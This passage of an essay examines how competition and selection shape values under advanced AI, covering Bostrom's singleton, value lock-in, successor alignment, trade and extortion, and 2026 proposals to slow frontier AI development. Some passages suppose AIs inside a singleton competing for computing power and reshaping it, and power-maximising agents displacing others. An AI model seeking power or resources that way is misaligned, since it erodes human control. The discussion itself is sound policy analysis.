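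Even with a right to refuse, selfish people never do worse than conditional cooperators in the model, because they can make the same choices and cheat whenever their AI allows it. Conditional cooperators can at best do equally well, so good behaviour can become universal without good values becoming more common.

### How well the assumptions fit real markets

Random matching is one of the model's least realistic assumptions, since customers choose shops and firms choose suppliers. Suppose 40% of meetings pair people of the same type and the rest remain random. If conditional cooperators again make up 40% of the population, the modified model gives them about 1.94 on average and selfish people about 1.85, so the cooperators' share would grow instead of shrinking. But people would need some way to find partners of their own type, and in the model nobody can see anyone's type.

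Knowing a partner's record can help sustain cooperation. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) studies people who meet at random but see a few of each partner's past actions. It shows that cooperation can last in various settings of this kind, even if a small part of the population always behaves in a fixed way.

Repeated meetings alone might make things worse for users of the moral AI. Cooperation in repeated games depends on punishing defectors. An AI that can only cooperate can't punish anyone, so a selfish partner could exploit it in every round. Repetition helps only if the user can leave, or if other people hear about the cheating and respond to it.

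The law can punish cheats on the user's behalf. If the penalty for cheating a user of the moral AI averaged more than 2 points, cheating would earn less than the 3 points from cooperating. Selfish people would then cooperate with these users, and would want the moral AI too, because it would earn them 3 points from every partner. If courts caught only half of the cheats, the penalty would have to be more than 4 points.

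The model also assumes that preferences spread when they are profitable. This is plausible for business practices, because unprofitable firms close and profitable ones expand. It is less clear for people's moral preferences, because earning more money doesn't reliably give someone more children or imitators. The model predicts the direction of change but not its speed. If human preferences take generations to change, people would have time to introduce better labels, penalties or rules about whom to deal with before the demand for moral AI disappeared.

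## Whether selection on values can be stopped, and at what cost

A marketplace that admits only traders with a moral AI limits competition on a small scale. Protecting good values from selection everywhere would take much broader limits, and which limits are needed depends on the problem. Agreements that each side can verify may end a negative-sum dynamic, but power-maximisers have no reason to sign them. Containing power-maximisers would require stopping people from creating them, or restricting reproduction, space settlement or military power so that they couldn't grow large.

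### Bostrom's case for a singleton

In his 2004 paper on human evolution, Bostrom considered two ways to keep more efficient competitors from displacing minds that enjoy life. A society could prevent the competitors from arising, or it could change which traits give an advantage.

Prevention would be difficult even with perfect copying, because minds also change when they learn, gain new abilities or combine modules in new ways. Only a society that banned experiments and never reorganised itself could rule out all such changes, and Bostrom thought such a society undesirable in itself. It would also come too late, because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and Bostrom saw no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

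He therefore preferred to change the rewards. Laws and taxes already affect who prospers, so a government could tax minds that outsource their functions and subsidise those that remain whole. Suppose each group owns half of all wealth, and the outsourcers' wealth grows by 5% per period while that of the whole minds grows by 3%. A ban on outsourcing would limit everyone's growth to 3%. If the government instead took a fifth of the outsourcers' gains and gave it to the whole minds, both groups' wealth would grow by 4% and each would still own half.

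People who value happy minds could also pay for them voluntarily, but Bostrom gave three reasons why this might not be enough. More efficient rivals might rob the happy minds or get laws passed in their own favour. The happy minds or their descendants might stop wanting enjoyment. And even if millions of people wanted happy minds to exist in the distant future, each might spend their money on something else, knowing that their own contribution would make almost no difference.

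No country could keep up such a policy alone. If its taxes reduced its growth from 3% to 2% a year, a rival that started at the same size and kept growing at 3% would be twice as large after about 71 years. Selection would then act on countries instead of individuals, and a country that foresaw this might abandon the policy immediately. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution, because it would have no competitors to punish it for putting something ahead of growth.

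A singleton would need to prevent any internal group from growing strong enough to overthrow its constitution, perhaps with separate taxes for different kinds of mind and a ban on the most dangerous ones. It would also have to control its colonies. Bostrom suggested that it wait to settle space until it could build colonists that wanted to obey its basic laws and to pass that wish on, with checks that became stricter over time. The checks must keep improving because small risks add up. If each of 1,000 generations has a one-in-a-thousand chance of rebelling, the chance that at least one rebels is 63%. If the risk instead starts at one in a thousand and halves with every generation, the total risk stays below two in a thousand forever.

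A singleton could be a dictatorship, but it could also be a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine, or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforced. It could leave most of life alone and intervene only when something threatened its constitution.

Bostrom's claim that nothing less than a singleton would work assumes that protecting good values puts a society at a disadvantage that compounds over time. If the loss is small and happens only once, as Shulman argued is the case in the race to settle space, a good society could live beside its rivals without controlling them. A singleton on Earth might also meet rivals from elsewhere. When an audience member raised this, Carlsmith conceded that a civilisation that had limited its own competitiveness would lose to fully grown power-maximisers from another star, but he guessed that life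 is too rare for any to be within reach.

### Whether values can escape competition

A singleton would also have to preserve its own values. A 2022 essay discusses whether an agent's values will eventually stop affecting how well it competes. The essay suggests that many people who study the future of AI assume this will happen, but gives a probability of more than 30% that competition will continue to shape values indefinitely.

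Agents that postpone pursuing their values, like Shulman's Eudaimonians, must check that their successors still share them. Careless agents can skip the checks and try bolder designs.

Suppose a careful agent produces two successors in the time a careless one produces three. All of the careful agent's successors keep its values, while each of the careless agent's has an 80% chance of keeping them. The careless agent then has 2.4 faithful successors on average, so its values spread faster. If the chance were below two thirds, the careful agent's values would spread faster. Selection would therefore favour some intermediate amount of care. The essay's guess is that this amount would be lowest where there was new territory or technology to seize, because speed matters most there.

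In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the opposing case that AI with human-like general abilities would make it feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many different values. They argue that such AI could also run institutions that competently pursued those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Human institutions have never come close to this, partly because their members die and the next generation reinterprets the founders' wishes. Lock-in is a state in which neither competition nor drift can change the values that steer the future.

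The two sides mainly disagree about how hard it is to check a successor. A critic of the 2022 essay argued that an advanced AI would need to work out a theory of alignment only once, and that checking each upgrade would then be almost trivial. The critic added that the computing needed would be tiny compared with the damage a hostile successor could do. The author replied that alignment gets harder as the minds being aligned become more capable. A superintelligence could easily align a mind like a human's, but aligning another superintelligence of a new design might require new ideas every time.

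Careful agents lose a small share of their influence only once if the critic is right, but if the author is right, they lose influence in every generation and the disadvantage compounds. Current neural networks have no separate file that stores their goals, so transferring those goals to a new design is much harder than copying a text. But an exact copy has the same goals as the original, at least until it learns something new, so an agent can keep its values fairly safe by refusing to redesign itself. An agent with competitors usually can't do that without falling behind, but a singleton with mature technology might be able to. Lock-in is therefore much more plausible after competition ends.

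Even people who take lock-in seriously can be unsure about it. The Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* lists lock-in among the weakest parts of its author's argument that events this century could shape the very long run. It also describes the author's main discussion of lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy".

### Selection inside a singleton

Competition would continue within a singleton even after competition between countries ended. Departments would still compete for budgets, and factions for influence. The AIs that ran the singleton might also compete for computing power. If those that sought growth for its own sake gained more computing power, they could gradually change the whole singleton. According to the 2022 essay, a singleton that suppressed all internal competition might deteriorate and eventually collapse.

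The human body's defences against cancer suggest that this problem can be solved. But those defences evolved through competition among enormous numbers of bodies. There would be only one singleton, so it would have to get its defences right in advance or notice its mistakes in time to correct them.

If values can't escape competition, the consequences aren't all bad, because an AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would also find it hard to keep its goal. The winners might be more like an alien species shaped by evolution than a paperclip maximizer. The 2022 essay estimated that a future run by such beings would be about 10% as good as one in which humans stayed in control.

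People could still influence that future. Animals have kept some traits for hundreds of millions of years despite fierce competition, because many different strategies can be stable once others have adapted to them. The author therefore recommended building AIs that people would be glad to see flourish on their own terms, and delaying more powerful systems until someone knew how to do this. This is less ambitious than controlling evolution, and similar to Millidge's advice to make as many AIs as possible good from the start.

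### Too little control and too much

A society that can stop selection still has to decide whether it should. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require considerable limits on competition, at least for power-maximisers, and he finds this frightening. He compares such limits to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. A government that suppresses new kinds of mind before they grow strong does something similar.

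In his view, people tend to compare unlimited competition with their favourite version of control, which may not be the version they get. An attempt at control could produce totalitarian rule, or a world that, like an old guild, kept newcomers out and discouraged experiments until nobody learned anything new. Lock-in technology makes both outcomes worse, because whatever lets a good constitution last for millions of years would do the same for a bad one. Bostrom also warned that a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

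Greenblatt estimates that unchecked power-maximisers would reduce the future's value by about 20%. If a singleton would prevent that loss completely but might become a tyranny that made the future worthless, it would be worth creating only if the chance of tyranny was below 20%. If the tyranny would be worse than nothing, the acceptable chance would be even lower. It would be higher for someone who expects attackers to have the advantage in space, or who thinks competition would remove consciousness.

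There are options between a singleton and no limits. Someone in Carlsmith's audience remarked that his conclusion resembled how liberal democracies treat capitalism, which they constrain in specific ways without abolishing it, and Carlsmith more or less agreed. Some control may be necessary to stop people who want to cause suffering or who could destroy everything with a dangerous technology. But limits that work within one country don't solve the problem Bostrom raises, that a rival country may not have them.

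### Hanson on cultures that drift

Robin Hanson modeled how space settlement would proceed with nobody in control, yet he opposes a world government that would restrain competition. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argues that competition keeps cultures functional. Among early humans, moral norms banned violence, bragging and secret alliances, but the people who did best pretended to follow the norms while conspiring with their friends. Later, war drove the evolution of farming societies, and capitalism drove the evolution of industrial ones. Hanson thinks these forces produced most of our useful habits and abilities, though most people regard them as close to evil.

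Hanson believes selection on cultures has become too weak. Suppose a hundred rival cultures change some of their customs at random. Those that make harmful changes shrink or disappear, and people copy the rest. If a single world culture makes the same changes, no rival can replace it, and harmful customs accumulate. Hanson thinks this has been happening for some time in areas of life that markets don't govern, as people have grown rich and safe enough to return to the attitudes of foragers. He fears that insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, will eventually replace our civilisation and that much of what we cherish will be lost.

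A world government would then be protecting values that are already changing quickly and for the worse. Hanson would prefer to let capitalism run most things, with for-profit governments and investors who pay parents to raise profitable children. He hopes some of what we value, such as open inquiry, could survive as part of a culture that competes well.

Hanson's argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants to shield present values from competition and then leave them alone, because values can deteriorate even without a competitor. But by "maladaptive" he means bad at surviving, and a custom of caring for the weak might be maladaptive in that sense and still worth keeping. His remedy also relies on the process that Bostrom and Alexander fear, and he says himself that it would preserve good things only if we are lucky. Lock-in could stop cultural drift as well as selection, but it would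 also preserve any mistakes already accumulated.

### Trade between different values

Instead of one set of values winning, people with different values might make bargains that leave almost everyone satisfied. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, examines when this would work. It assumes that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as possible, and argues that most people are unlikely to agree on what those futures are, even with superintelligent advisers. People start with different views and would choose to reflect in different ways, and many wouldn't want to act on the conclusions they reached.

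Trade can help because people want different things. Suppose one group wants a traditional human utopia in the Milky Way and cares little about other galaxies, while another wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. If they split every galaxy equally, each gets about half of what it wants. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes everything else, both get nearly all of what they want. Groups could also trade if they differ in patience or willingness to take risks. AI could make such deals easier by finding them and enforcing contracts that nobody could break.

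Two groups gain little from trade if each wants as much as possible of one thing and the two things are incompatible. In Forethought's example, two people who value the worship of different gods would have less to offer each other than either would have to offer an environmentalist. If two such groups each own half of the universe, each gets half of what it wants with or without trade, unless they can find something that serves both aims. For example, a group that values bliss and one that values wisdom might each get 80% of what it wants from a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Power-maximisers are among the worst trading partners by this standard, since they want to use everything for growth.

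The result also depends on who has something to trade, and people with good values can't bargain if selection has already removed them. Forethought roughly guesses that if 1% of people have suitable altruistic values, they might make up about 10% of those whose desires keep growing with their resources, who are the people who would care most about distant galaxies. William MacAskill, a co-author, had earlier estimated that the future's expected value, if humanity survives, is less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to between 5% and 10% because of the arguments about agreement and trade.

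Threats could spoil this. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to torture animals unless Bob pays her. Even if Bob pays and no animal suffers, he is worse off than if Alice had never existed. If threats sometimes fail and people carry them out, the damage could be enormous. Suppose 1% of all resources went into carrying out threats, and each unit did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary unit does good. For every 100 units of resources, threats would do 100 units of harm and everything else would do 99 units of good, so the future would be worse than nothing.

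In a world of traders, people with good values are probably less willing to make threats and could lose most of what they own through extortion. Trade creates this disadvantage and can't remove it. Forethought recommends working hard to prevent such threats, even if that takes considerable resources, but isn't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would last. Preventing extortion might therefore require something like Bostrom's least intrusive kind of singleton, which would do little except enforce contracts and punish extortion.

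Other arrangements could also close off good futures. A majority might ban something it doesn't value but a minority treasures, and if only a few people hold power, there may be nobody to bargain for the best values. Some people's wishes, however, would take only a tiny share of cosmic resources to satisfy. Forethought suggests granting those wishes, since almost nobody else would miss the resources.

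### Limits proposed for AI developers in 2026

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". It said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to make a future slowdown possible but weren't yet asking for one.

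Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation the letter addresses. The companies' leaders increasingly agree that progress may soon have to slow, but none can risk slowing down alone. Because this race is negative-sum, better tools for verification and agreement are the right kind of remedy, though they would do nothing about a developer that preferred racing to a joint slowdown.

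Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such cooperation difficult. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

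In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of advanced models, submit the models to independent tests and admit the embedded evaluators. According to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026), the government could block unsafe models, and companies would have to meet safety thresholds before going further. They would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.

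A company that adopts the waiting period alone falls further behind its rivals with each generation of AI, but a law requiring every developer to wait would remove this disadvantage. Suppose a developer needs 180 days to build each generation, and a 60-day wait raises this to 240. In 720 days it builds three generations, while a rival that doesn't wait builds four. The example exaggerates the delay, because researchers could continue working with older models during the wait.

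On its own, Anthropic has nevertheless adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety work, and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

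Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic is offering to slow to 85 km/h when it should stop the car. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of full self-improvement and dangerous levels of capability. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days. With the proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days per wait, the total would be about 12 to 18 months, which might be enough to learn something important about the new models.

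Whether such rules would slow anyone depends on how well outsiders can check compliance. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the proposals but doubts that they would constrain companies. A company could satisfy the law without changing its behaviour by writing a risk report that looked adequate. Embedded evaluators could help, but companies have so far given them less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

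Others worry that the rules would protect the companies that proposed them. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that only large developers can afford the lawyers such rules require. Those developers could help to write the rules and then shut out newcomers. He adds that Amodei, who says a lot about aligning AI, doesn't discuss aligning the officials who could stop it. His objection is a small version of Carlsmith's worry about guilds. The rules would apply only to the most advanced models, so they wouldn't affect most start-ups, but a newcomer that reached the frontier would face all of them at once. Amodei does want companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed the rules, so incumbents could still be sued.

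Some proposals restrict particular competitors instead of asking everyone to slow down. Amodei wants to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and remote access to data centres, so that a slowdown doesn't let an authoritarian state take the lead. This addresses a value asymmetry by weakening a rival whose values he fears, though he also hopes for an eventual agreement with that rival. He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Such a ban would prevent a class of agents from arising, which is the first of Bostrom's two remedies. If other countries didn't adopt the ban, it would have the weakness Bostrom identified.

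The US government has already shown that it can delay a model. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable. A government can do this alone, but that doesn't slow developers in other countries. Governments had not agreed on a way to slow them when the employees wrote in their letter that the world still lacked the tools to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole.
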